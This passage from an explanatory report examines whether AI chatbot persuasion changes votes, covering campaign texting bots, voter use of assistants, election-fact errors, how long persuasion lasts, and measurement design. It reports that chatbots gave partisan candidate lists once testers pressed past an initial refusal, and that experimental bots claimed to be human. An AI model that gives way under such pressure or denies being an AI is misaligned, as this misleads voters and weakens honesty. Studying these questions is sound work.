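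Voters may be easier to persuade in a state court race than in a presidential election, as the leaflet experiment in North Carolina suggested. Joe Bachman, who co-founded Defend Our Courts, said that less than two months before the vote, most residents still didn't know whom they would support. But Convos's chief executive, Tom Carroll, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the assistant drew only on material from Defend Our Courts. Having few facts to use could make it much less persuasive than the chatbots in the experiments.

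At a 2-point effect, the campaign would have gained 426 votes, or one for every 2,750 people it texted. Taylor won easily, so those votes made no difference to the result. If all 426 people had otherwise voted for Taylor's opponent, the margin would have changed by 852 votes. Even an effect five times as large would change the margin by fewer than 4,300 votes, after texts to more than a million people. To gain many more votes, a campaign would have to get far more people to reply.

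### AI outreach in the 2026 midterms

Wisconsin's conversation rate was high compared with others from 2026. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. He said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange at least ten texts, which would mean long conversations with 0.5–2% of recipients. These are the vendor's own figures, and others may count some of these conversations as short replies, but they are close to the 0.9% that Chen and colleagues got from social media with a payment.

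The rate could fall as more campaigns use the technique. Voters are already ignoring political texts, and Apple has added features that filter them out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

Convos worked on ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had reached about half that number. Nobody knows how many campaigns use such bots, because few clients want to talk about it. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, but some Democrats have adopted it despite their doubts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used chatbots to text voters even though he was "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centres.

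Campaigns can also use the bots to learn about voters. The bots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this information in later messages. A conversation that doesn't change the voter's mind may still be worth $4 to a campaign that would otherwise have to pay for a survey.

Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

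This spending doesn't measure AI's effect, because most of the money would have bought the same space for an advertisement made by people. To find the effect, we would have to know how much more persuasive the AI version was, or how many advertisements ran only because AI made them cheap to produce. We also can't divide $187 million by Chen and colleagues' $100 and conclude that AI won 1.87 million votes. Their figure is the cost of showing one message to one person, while much of an advertising budget goes on showing messages to the same people again.

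### How people judge AI outreach

One possible reason for the low response is that people don't want to discuss politics with a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how people judge such contact before it happens. They told 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about a campaign that wanted to discuss an issue each person considered very important. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it would use a human or a chatbot.

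In both countries, people responded more negatively to the chatbot than to the human on five measures. They found it less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Openly persuasive outreach did worse than informational outreach on the same five measures.

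The sixth measure, willingness to take part, matters most for reach. Persuasive intent lowered it in Britain, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not report a penalty for AI on this measure in either country. People may dislike the idea of a campaign chatbot and still be about as willing to answer one as they are to answer a human campaigner. If so, most people who ignore these texts would probably ignore any campaign text.

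The damage to trust could still lose a campaign votes, because it may extend to people who never reply. In Wisconsin, about 1.15 million people received a text but had no substantive conversation. If one in 2,700 of them had turned against Taylor because of the text, the campaign would have lost 426 votes, as many as a 2-point effect would have gained. An experiment that only studies people who talk to a chatbot would not measure this loss. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants read an explicit description, whereas someone who glances at a text and deletes it may never notice that an AI was involved.

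Voters are more likely to notice that they are talking to an AI where the law requires campaigns to tell them. California and North Dakota make campaigns say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosure may matter less once the conversation has begun. Chen and colleagues had some chatbots claim to be human and others admit to being AI, and found no difference in how much the two groups changed people's opinions, either immediately or five weeks later.

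### Voters who start the conversation

Voters come to general assistants such as ChatGPT on their own. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR in October 2026 that he had spent hours with ChatGPT going over the races on his ballot. Other voters said they used chatbots to compare candidates for governor, check viral claims and research minor contests that get little news coverage.

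Surveys suggest that such voters are a minority, but a large one:

- About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey that NPR cites. That is about a fifth of all adults, though the question wasn't about politics.
- Between 10% and 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*.
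- 21% of voters under 35 said they would actively seek information from chatbots for the 2026 election, compared with 8% of those over 65, in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Among the younger group, 69% expected to rely on social media.

Estimates of how many questions people actually ask are much lower. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate by Evertune, an AI-marketing company, that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. If 10–15% of adults (26 to 39 million people) use chatbots to learn about elections, that is one question a week for every 40 to 60 of them. Either most of them ask very rarely or Evertune's estimate is too low. Even so, 650,000 questions a week is about 30 times the number of conversations in the whole Wisconsin campaign.

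Few people seem to ask AI directly whom or what to vote for. Anthropic found such requests in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in a sample from late September 2026. They probably became more common as election day approached. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, the most common uses among people who had used AI for politics, or might, were summarising news (44%) and checking facts (43%).

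### Errors and recommendations

Chatbots often get election facts wrong, and the error rate depends on the question. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead someone, for example into missing a deadline.

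Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of the work through an interface for software developers. The researchers said they had compared those answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar.

A Forum AI study of a wider range of election questions found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Chatbots did better with foreign propaganda, correctly debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia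 Inquirer (2026) that critics should consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours on research. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search instead, but the AI tools have become more accurate.

Wrong deadlines from chatbots could have a small effect on the margin, even though they aren't designed to favour a candidate, because the people who rely on chatbots most are the most likely to miss their chance to vote. In the United States these people are disproportionately young, so a party with many young supporters would lose more votes from the same error rate.

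NPR also tested whether chatbots would recommend candidates. Its reporters posed as three New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots about state races. All five refused at first. But when the reporters said they were in a hurry, or asked again, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. None gave the independent a list. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw out such answers and doesn't reflect how most people use ChatGPT.

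These lists matched the reporters' stated preferences. A liberal who gets a list of liberal candidates will mostly vote as they would have anyway, perhaps with more confidence, the effect that behavioural scientist Rafael Batista described to NPR. The lists could matter more in a primary or a nonpartisan race, where party labels don't tell voters which candidate shares their views. The independent voter, who had the most room to be persuaded, got no recommendation.

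### A slight lean in a popular assistant

In Wisconsin, wider exposure could have made up for a weaker effect. Suppose 10% of the 1,172,587 voters in the campaign, or about 117,000 people, had asked the same assistant about the race. To gain 426 votes, its answers would have had to change support for Taylor by only 0.36 percentage points, less than a fifth of the effect we assumed for the campaign's chatbot. An effect of 2 points would have gained about 2,345 votes without anyone paying to send texts.

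Voters may also be less suspicious of a general assistant than of a campaign's bot, because people who consult an assistant presumably expect fair answers. Rivals would find it hard to respond, because they can't see what the assistant tells each person.

In reality, people use several assistants, and leans in opposite directions would partly cancel out. A lean would be most dangerous if it came from something the assistants all share, such as the material they find online. Velez warned that current tools probably benefit more vocal candidates. Campaigns are also writing material for chatbots to repeat, which is called generative engine optimisation. As part of this effort, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study that produced the estimate of 650,000 questions a week. The study used Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign to look for ways to adapt to AI.

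The study of seven AI products found two other ways answers could be biased. The chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources when researchers asked about criticisms from candidates' opponents. When asked who was winning, all seven commonly cited prediction markets, where people bet on the result. Those odds could influence people who vote strategically.

It is still unclear whether the assistants consistently lean towards one side. During the 2024 presidential campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). Researchers there are also studying the answers voters get, which can vary from user to user, and said it was too early for definite conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

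An AI assistant can affect votes without arguing for a candidate. Researchers at Stanford built an AI voter guide on information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and tested it with 2,474 voters in California and Texas in 2024. Those who used it said they were more likely to vote, and the candidates they chose matched their policy views more closely than those chosen by a comparison group. If neutral information can bring people's votes closer to their own views, slanted information could presumably move them further away, but the experiment did not test a slanted guide.

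## Whether a changed survey answer becomes a changed vote

Most experiments on AI and elections record what people say a few minutes after a conversation. A changed answer matters to an election only if the person votes and still holds the new preference when they do.

### How long the effect lasts

Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again about six weeks after the conversation, and 84% replied. The researchers estimate that 34% of the shift in candidate preference remained. If everyone who didn't reply had returned to their original view, the figure would be about a quarter.

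Both estimates compare each person's change at follow-up with their change straight after the conversation. With this method, inconsistent answers can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a voter whose settled position is 60 on the 0-to-100 scale happens to answer 56 before the conversation, then 60 both straight after it and six weeks later. The conversation had no effect, yet the whole four-point change appears to have lasted. Lin and colleagues adjust for the first answer, but even then, if answers varied at random around fixed views and the chatbot had no effect, the method could show nearly half of the change persisting. They checked the method with simulations that assume the first answer contains no random error.

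Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem. By then, the gap in preference between the groups, which had talked to rival chatbots, had shrunk to 26% of its original size. The remaining gap of about three quarters of a point is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size.

The effects on stated votes lasted better, but not equally for both candidates. At follow-up, Harris's share was still 3.0 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, almost the same as the immediate gap of 3.1 points. The gap in Trump's share fell from 2.2 points to zero. Both follow-up figures have margins of error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. A reasonable guess is that about a third of the effect lasts six weeks, but the data would also fit a much larger or smaller share.

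The longest follow-up comes from experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants to rate the same British policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
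| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, the AI kept about a seventh of its effect and was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans. The humans' effect may have faded at the same rate, since keeping a seventh would have left them with about 1 point, which is well within the confidence interval. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster. They had some reason to expect it would, because the AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to question them, and opinions formed with less thought tend to be less durable. They hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return for it as people who had talked to a human.

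The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on tuition fees, the chatbot's effect fell from about 13 points to 5 in a month. At that rate, an effect of 12.9 points would almost disappear within ten months, but 1.9 points remained in the other experiment. The two experiments used different issues and models, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

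### The timing of a campaign

Because persuasion fades, a conversation close to the election should affect the vote more than an early one. At the US estimate, 100,000 conversations would change the margin by about 2,600 votes if everyone voted on the day of their conversation, but by about 870 if a third of the effect remained on election day.

But voters may be harder to persuade late in a campaign, as Working America's canvassers found in Ohio. If a third of an early conversation's effect lasts until election day, a late conversation gains more votes as long as its immediate effect is more than a third as large. Lin and colleagues recruited participants for their presidential experiment in August and September, so it didn't measure how persuasive a late conversation would be.

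The Massachusetts experiment found large effects in the week before the vote, so late persuasion is possible when the subject is unfamiliar. A campaign in a little-known contest might therefore be able to wait until the last days without meeting much more resistance. People who vote early or by post also have less time to return to their original view before voting.

### Repeated conversations

A campaign, or a general assistant that someone consults every week, might make up for fading by talking to the same person again. If a third of any effect survives each month and each new conversation adds as much as the first, monthly conversations would bring the total to 1.33 times the effect of a single conversation after the second, 1.44 times after the third, and never more than 1.5 times. More frequent conversations would produce a larger total because less would fade in between. But later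 conversations may add less, since the chatbot will already have used its best facts.

The best evidence on repetition comes from partisan news. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had Americans read a short article, either about legalising marijuana, from Fox News or MSNBC, or about grocery shopping, and questioned them again one and two weeks later. The Fox article moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect was at least as large after two weeks, although these participants had been free to choose another article in the meantime. Two other experiments dealt with breaking up large technology companies. Within a week, an MSNBC video lost about half of its effect on how many companies people wanted to break up, and a Fox article lost almost all of its effect.

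In the marijuana experiment, some people read two articles from the same outlet, a week apart. Baum and colleagues found no reliable evidence that two articles persuaded people more than one did, but their estimates were extremely imprecise. The effect of two Fox articles could have been nearly six times the effect of one, or more than four times as large in the opposite direction. Only 1,194 people were randomly assigned both articles, with at most 148 in each of the nine combinations of articles.

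Baum and colleagues calculated how many people an experiment would need to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect of two Fox articles from the effect of one. Even if the second article added as much as the first, the experiment would need 33,083 people to test all nine combinations, or 11,028 to test only the three that matter most.

These numbers are so large because one article has a small effect. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many people. If the first article's effect had faded to a third of its original size by the time people read the second, the simplest version of the experiment would need about 99,000 people.

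Accumulation might be easier to detect with AI, because a conversation about policy can have a much larger effect than a news article. If the effect were three times that of the Fox article, relative to how much people's opinions vary, the required sample would fall from 99,000 back to about 11,000. That is expensive but possible, since the British experiments of 2025 collected nearly 77,000 responses. Getting the same people to come back several times would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their work on expert persuaders, leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

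### Petitions and donations

Even a lasting change of opinion may not lead someone to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly in two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. Language models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each participant outside the control group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. The control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

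People who agreed to sign then had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and accept emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed these steps. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The AI had less effect on giving and fundraising. In the first experiment, people received a bonus of between £0.50 and £4 and could donate part of it to the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave about 8p more on average. They also did slightly more of a tedious task, clicking the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

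In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised charitable donations more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

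Whether persuasion lasts matters more for votes than for petitions. A signature still counts if the signer loses interest the next day, but a voter has to be willing to act on the day they vote. A chatbot that can get an immediate signature may not be able to get someone to the polls weeks later.

### Whether changed opinions predict actions

In the petition experiments, the AI conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The first experiment tested five models with three kinds of instruction each. Across these 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

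The experiments had too few conditions to show that the two are unrelated. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to +0.55. With eight, the range for a measured correlation of 0.18 is −0.60 to +0.79. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so its estimated effect on signing could be wrong by several points, and such errors pull the measured correlation towards zero.

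The data can still rule out a very close link between opinions and signatures in the first experiment. Across the same 15 conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly (0.87) with how much their support for the petition changed. A link that strong between opinions and signatures would probably have shown up too.

These correlations also compare conditions, not individuals, so we can't tell from them whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing, and a correlation near zero means only that the best strategy for changing opinions wasn't the best for getting signatures.

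In the second experiment, telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. So the number of factual claims, which explains much of AI's advantage in changing opinions, may matter much less when a campaign wants people to act.

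Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who had. This analysis was exploratory, though a further check suggested that supporters' lack of room to move on the opinion scale didn't explain the pattern. The pattern fits the distinction between persuasion and mobilisation, since a supporter can sign without changing their mind, and a sceptic who becomes slightly more favourable may still not care enough to sign.

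The gap between opinion and action probably matters most for turnout. People who are going to vote anyway can choose a different candidate without extra effort, so a lasting change in preference may be enough to change their vote. But someone who would otherwise stay at home also has to go and vote, which usually takes more effort than filling in an online form.

### Stated likelihood of voting

Lin and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to vote, and the results differ between countries. For each candidate, this table compares the ratings supporters gave after talking to that candidate's chatbot with the ratings given by supporters who talked to the rival's.

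| Supporters of | Difference in stated likelihood of voting (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Carney | 0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Poilievre | 1.6 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
| Trzaskowski | 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| Nawrocki | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.0 |

The Canadian averages are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are consistent with the American ones, because the Canadian groups were smaller and both confidence intervals include an effect of 2 points. The two Polish results are harder to reconcile with each other.

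The American gains came mostly from supporters who weren't already certain to vote. This result most resembles the petition experiments, where the AI mainly got existing supporters to act. In Canada, supporters of both leaders who were less certain to vote also rated themselves 5 to 6 points more likely to do so after talking to their own side's chatbot, though some of that rise would probably have happened without a conversation.

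We can't read these ratings as probabilities. The median American participant claimed to be 100% likely to vote, but roughly a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections. So a rise of 2 points on this scale may not mean that two more people in every hundred will vote.

### Objections to the survey evidence

Reviewers of the study by Lin and colleagues questioned how well its results would apply to a campaign. In the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one argued that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that "real-life distractions, cynicism, or reluctance might yield lower persuasion".

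The authors largely accepted this. They added to the paper that campaigns would struggle to get voters, especially the opponent's supporters, to talk to a chatbot, and that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI may be easier to persuade than others.

Participants in the experiment were far more engaged than voters contacted by a campaign. Of the 2,457 Americans who answered the opening questions, 94% completed the study. Their first messages to the chatbot averaged about 32 words, and later ones were only slightly shorter. In Wisconsin, at most 2% of the voters who received a campaign's text had a substantive conversation with its assistant. Such a low response rate mostly limits how many people a chatbot can reach. The effect on each person would also be smaller if the few who reply are more distracted or suspicious than the participants were, or already on the campaign's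 side.

Another reviewer pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale would still vote the same way. The authors replied that they had also asked participants whom they would vote for, and that these answers changed too. In Canada and Poland, chatbots raised stated support for a candidate by about 10 percentage points among people who had not originally supported that candidate. This answers the objection about the scale, but participants stated their vote in the same survey, a few minutes after the conversation.

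The reviewers Vargiu and Nai objected that a single scale running from one candidate to the other combines a voter's opinions of the two. A score of 50 could mean that the voter likes both candidates, dislikes both or has no interest in either. The question about votes is more useful for this reason too.

Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. In their work on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain effects that last for months. Someone who agreed with the AI out of politeness would have little reason to do so again ten months later. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion that faded. The petitions are better evidence against politeness, because signing meant giving a name and email address to a campaign group. But people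 signed during a paid survey, right after an AI had urged them to.

### Evidence from real elections

The peer reviewers also criticised Lin and colleagues for not measuring behaviour, such as turnout. The researchers replied that they had tried not to influence the election. Before the US vote, they told participants that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and that its messages weren't impartial advice. Checking who voted would therefore have measured the conversation's effect only after the researchers had tried to undo it.

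Neither the study by Lin and colleagues nor the petition and expert-persuader experiments included a check of participants' turnout against official records or a post-election survey of how they had voted. The results therefore don't directly measure whether stated preferences became votes.

An older field experiment measured a chatbot's effect on turnout, but it tested reminders instead of persuasion. In *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, Mann (2020) studied users of Resistbot, a chatbot that helps people write to members of Congress. Before a 2019 election, Resistbot reminded users to vote and gave them information about polling places and hours. This raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 had found smaller but statistically significant increases.

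The 1.8-point increase is about seven times the effect of Haenschen's text messages, probably because Resistbot's users had already chosen to use a political chatbot. A reminder from a familiar service may also get more attention than a text from an unknown sender. Mann's experiment predates today's language models, which can answer questions and help someone plan when to vote. Those abilities might increase the effect on turnout, but an experiment on voting reminders doesn't test whether a conversation can change which candidate someone votes for.

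## Why effects on an election result are hard to measure

To find out whether AI persuasion changes real votes, researchers would have to run an experiment during an election, on people who may ignore the chatbot and who vote in secret. An effect large enough to decide a close race can be too small for such an experiment to detect.

### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* explains the idea by imagining the same experiment repeated a huge number of times and asking how often the result would be statistically significant. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For a vote between two candidates, the number of people they need in each group is roughly

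```
n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²
```

Here p is the target candidate's share of the vote and d is the difference the researchers want to detect, written as a proportion. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In a close race p is about 0.5, and the formula simplifies to 3.92 / d². Detecting a difference of 0.5 percentage points (d = 0.005) takes about 157,000 people per group. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

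Small experiments can also give misleading results. With 10,000 people per group, a true effect of 0.5 percentage points would produce a significant result only about 11% of the time. An estimate would have to reach about 1.4 points to be significant, so nearly every significant result would be at least about 2.8 times the true effect.

Low engagement makes an effect much harder to measure. Suppose 2% of the people a campaign invites to chat accept, and the conversation raises support for the target candidate by 3 pp among them. Average support then differs by only 0.06 pp between the invited and uninvited groups, and an experiment needs about 11 million people per group to detect that. Yet if the campaign invited ten million voters in a two-candidate race, the same effect would change the margin by about 12,000 votes. That could decide a close election, even though no experiment of practical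 size would detect the effect.

Researchers can study fewer people if they know how each person voted before, because they can subtract the predictable part of each vote. If past votes explain a share R² of the variation, researchers need only (1 − R²) times as many people. With an R² of 90%, they need about 1.1 million people per group instead of 11 million. An R² that high may be realistic for loyal partisans, but campaigns that use chatbots mostly target undecided voters, whose past votes predict their choices less well.

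Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, recommends placebo-controlled experiments, among other designs, for treatments that are hard to deliver. A campaign could send everyone the same invitation, then randomly assign those who reply to a political conversation or one about something else. Researchers would compare only the people who replied. To detect a 3-point effect, they would need about 4,400 conversations per group. At a 2% acceptance rate, that takes about 218,000 invitations per group, a fiftieth of the 11 million needed without a placebo. But this design misses any backlash among people who never reply.

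### Votes that researchers can't see

Because ballots are secret, official records in some countries show who voted but not for whom. Researchers have to ask people how they voted or use the vote totals for precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes.

Surveying people about their vote can bias the estimate if the treatment affects who answers. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on votes, and each group has 500 supporters and 500 opponents of the target candidate. In the control group, 40% of supporters and 40% of opponents answer the survey, so 200 of the 400 respondents (50%) support the candidate. In the treatment group, the chatbot irritates some opponents, and the response rate among opponents falls to 38%. Supporters then make up 200 of 390 respondents, or 51.3%. The survey shows an effect of 1.3 percentage points that doesn't exist, and a larger sample would make the researchers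 more confident in this result without correcting it.

Surveys are also expensive, since most people who receive a campaign's message won't answer questions about it afterwards. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) argues that common designs often cost too much and are vulnerable to bias, and proposes combining several practices that work best together. Researchers recruit people to an online survey before randomising them, so they spend nothing on treating people who would never have answered. This first survey also records each person's starting views. Researchers combine answers to several questions into an index, which is less noisy than any single answer, and use a placebo to identify the people in the control group who would have engaged with the message. People who join a survey panel may still respond differently from other voters.

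Precinct totals avoid both problems because they count every real vote. The campaign could contact voters in randomly chosen precincts and leave the others alone. The cost is in power, because people in one precinct tend to vote alike, and a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand people from all over the country. For precincts of m voters, the required number of people grows by a factor of

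```
1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

where ρ (rho) measures how similar the voters in a precinct are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 voters per precinct and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 51. The 157,000 people per group become 8 million, in 8,000 precincts. Adjusting for each precinct's previous result can remove much of this penalty. Even so, a total can't show whether the campaign persuaded opponents or brought out supporters who would have stayed at home.

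### When treated voters influence the control group

An ordinary experiment compares people who received a treatment with people who didn't, which is only valid if treating one person doesn't affect anybody else's vote. If opinions spread as they do in the network models, that assumption is false and the comparison is biased.

Suppose 40% of the voters in 1,000 two-voter households would support a candidate without a campaign. Researchers randomly pick one voter in each household to talk to a chatbot and use the other as the control. The conversation raises support by 4 percentage points among those who have it, and 60% of that effect passes to their housemates, the share Nickerson found for turnout. The treated group now has 440 supporters and the control group has 424. The comparison shows a difference of 1.6 points, or 16 votes, although the campaign gained 64. The measured difference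 shrinks as more of the effect passes to housemates. If converts instead turned their housemates against the candidate, the comparison would overstate the gain.

Cluster randomisation fixes this by assigning connected people to the same group. If both members of a household are always in the same group, researchers can compare households with one treated person to households with none. In the example, support is 43.2% in households with a treated person and 40% in the others. The difference of 3.2 percentage points across 2,000 people gives the correct 64 votes.

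Influence that spreads from one household to another would still contaminate the comparison. Researchers can use larger clusters, such as towns, but then they have fewer clusters and less statistical power. They can also vary the share of people treated in each town, then estimate the spread by comparing untreated people in towns where half the voters got an invitation with people in towns where nobody did.

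Exposure mapping is an alternative when researchers know who is connected to whom. They group people by how the chatbot could have influenced them, for example into those who talked to it, those who didn't but have a friend who did, and those with neither kind of contact. These groups aren't directly comparable, even though chance decided who talked to the chatbot. If half of all people talk to it, someone with one friend has a 50% chance of having a friend who did, while someone with five friends has a 97% chance. People with many friends are therefore overrepresented in the second group. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to end up in their group.

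The result's accuracy depends on how well researchers map each person's exposure to influence from friends. If people change their minds only after two friends have, as in a complex contagion, a category for "at least one treated friend" mixes people who got enough influence with people who didn't. Friends the researchers don't know about and accounts posing as friends also cause errors.

### Friends who are alike

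Without an experiment, researchers might follow a social network over time and check whether people change their votes after their friends do. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that this method generally can't separate influence from similarity. People choose friends who resemble them, and that resemblance can lead both friends to change their votes.

Suppose half of all voters own small businesses, each voter has one friend, and owners are friends only with other owners. A tax proposal leads 20% of the owners to switch to candidate A in September, and 20% of the remaining owners to switch in October. Nobody else switches, and no voter influences another. Among voters who had not switched by the end of September, those whose friend had switched must be owners, so they have a 20% chance of switching in October. Those whose friend had not switched may or may not be owners, and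 their chance is only about 8%. A friend's switch therefore appears to more than double a voter's chance of switching, even though the tax proposal caused every switch.

Checking who switched first does not help, because the friend did switch first. Researchers could remove the false effect in this example by adjusting for business ownership. In a real network, they would have to adjust for every trait that affects both friendship and voting, including traits they had not thought to measure.

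The same difficulty arises with AI accounts. If users who interact with a network of fake accounts later move towards the candidate it promotes, the accounts may have persuaded them, or the users may already have been moving towards that candidate and sought out content that matched their views.

### Finding out who saw what

Researchers studying an influence campaign they didn't run need to know who saw it. A covert operator won't provide a list, and conversations with chatbots are private. Researchers can therefore use only what the companies share and what people do in public.

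Shares and comments are a poor measure of what people see online. Budak and colleagues point out that researchers often rely on them because platforms rarely publish figures on what people see. They cite a study of Facebook in which 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Counting only the widely shared links would therefore have made fake news's share of clicks look nearly three times as large as it was.

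Posts can also follow votes rather than cause them. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) sorted tweets by whether they supported or opposed Europe and Russia. Pro-European posts surged immediately after the first round of voting, too late to affect that round.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to elections. But *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes why this is difficult in practice. Researchers have to specify the data they want, but only the platform knows what it holds. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which draws up the formal request, and the platform can ask for changes. Most requests will probably go to the regulators in Ireland and the Netherlands, where most of the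 large platforms have their European base, and Goanta and colleagues warn of a backlog.

Platforms also offer tools for collecting public posts, but they set the terms of access. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track Facebook posts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million over researchers' access to data. X had turned down researchers based outside the EU and given those it accepted a default allowance of a million posts a month for six months. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority staff, defends X's conduct as consistent with a plain reading of the law and quotes the Commission's acknowledgement that other platforms have "even more restrictive quotas".

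AI companies share even less. They publish totals, such as Anthropic's estimate of how often Americans ask Claude for voting recommendations, and accounts of some influence operations they have shut down. They don't give outside researchers a list of which users received which political answers, with good reason, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post. If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, even the model's developer has no record of the answers.

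Researchers can bypass the companies through data donation, in which users download their own records and share them. A donated history can be more accurate than the reconstructed Twitter feeds in Eady and colleagues' study, but it covers only volunteers, and people who had embarrassing or extreme conversations may be the least willing to donate.

### Romania's annulled election

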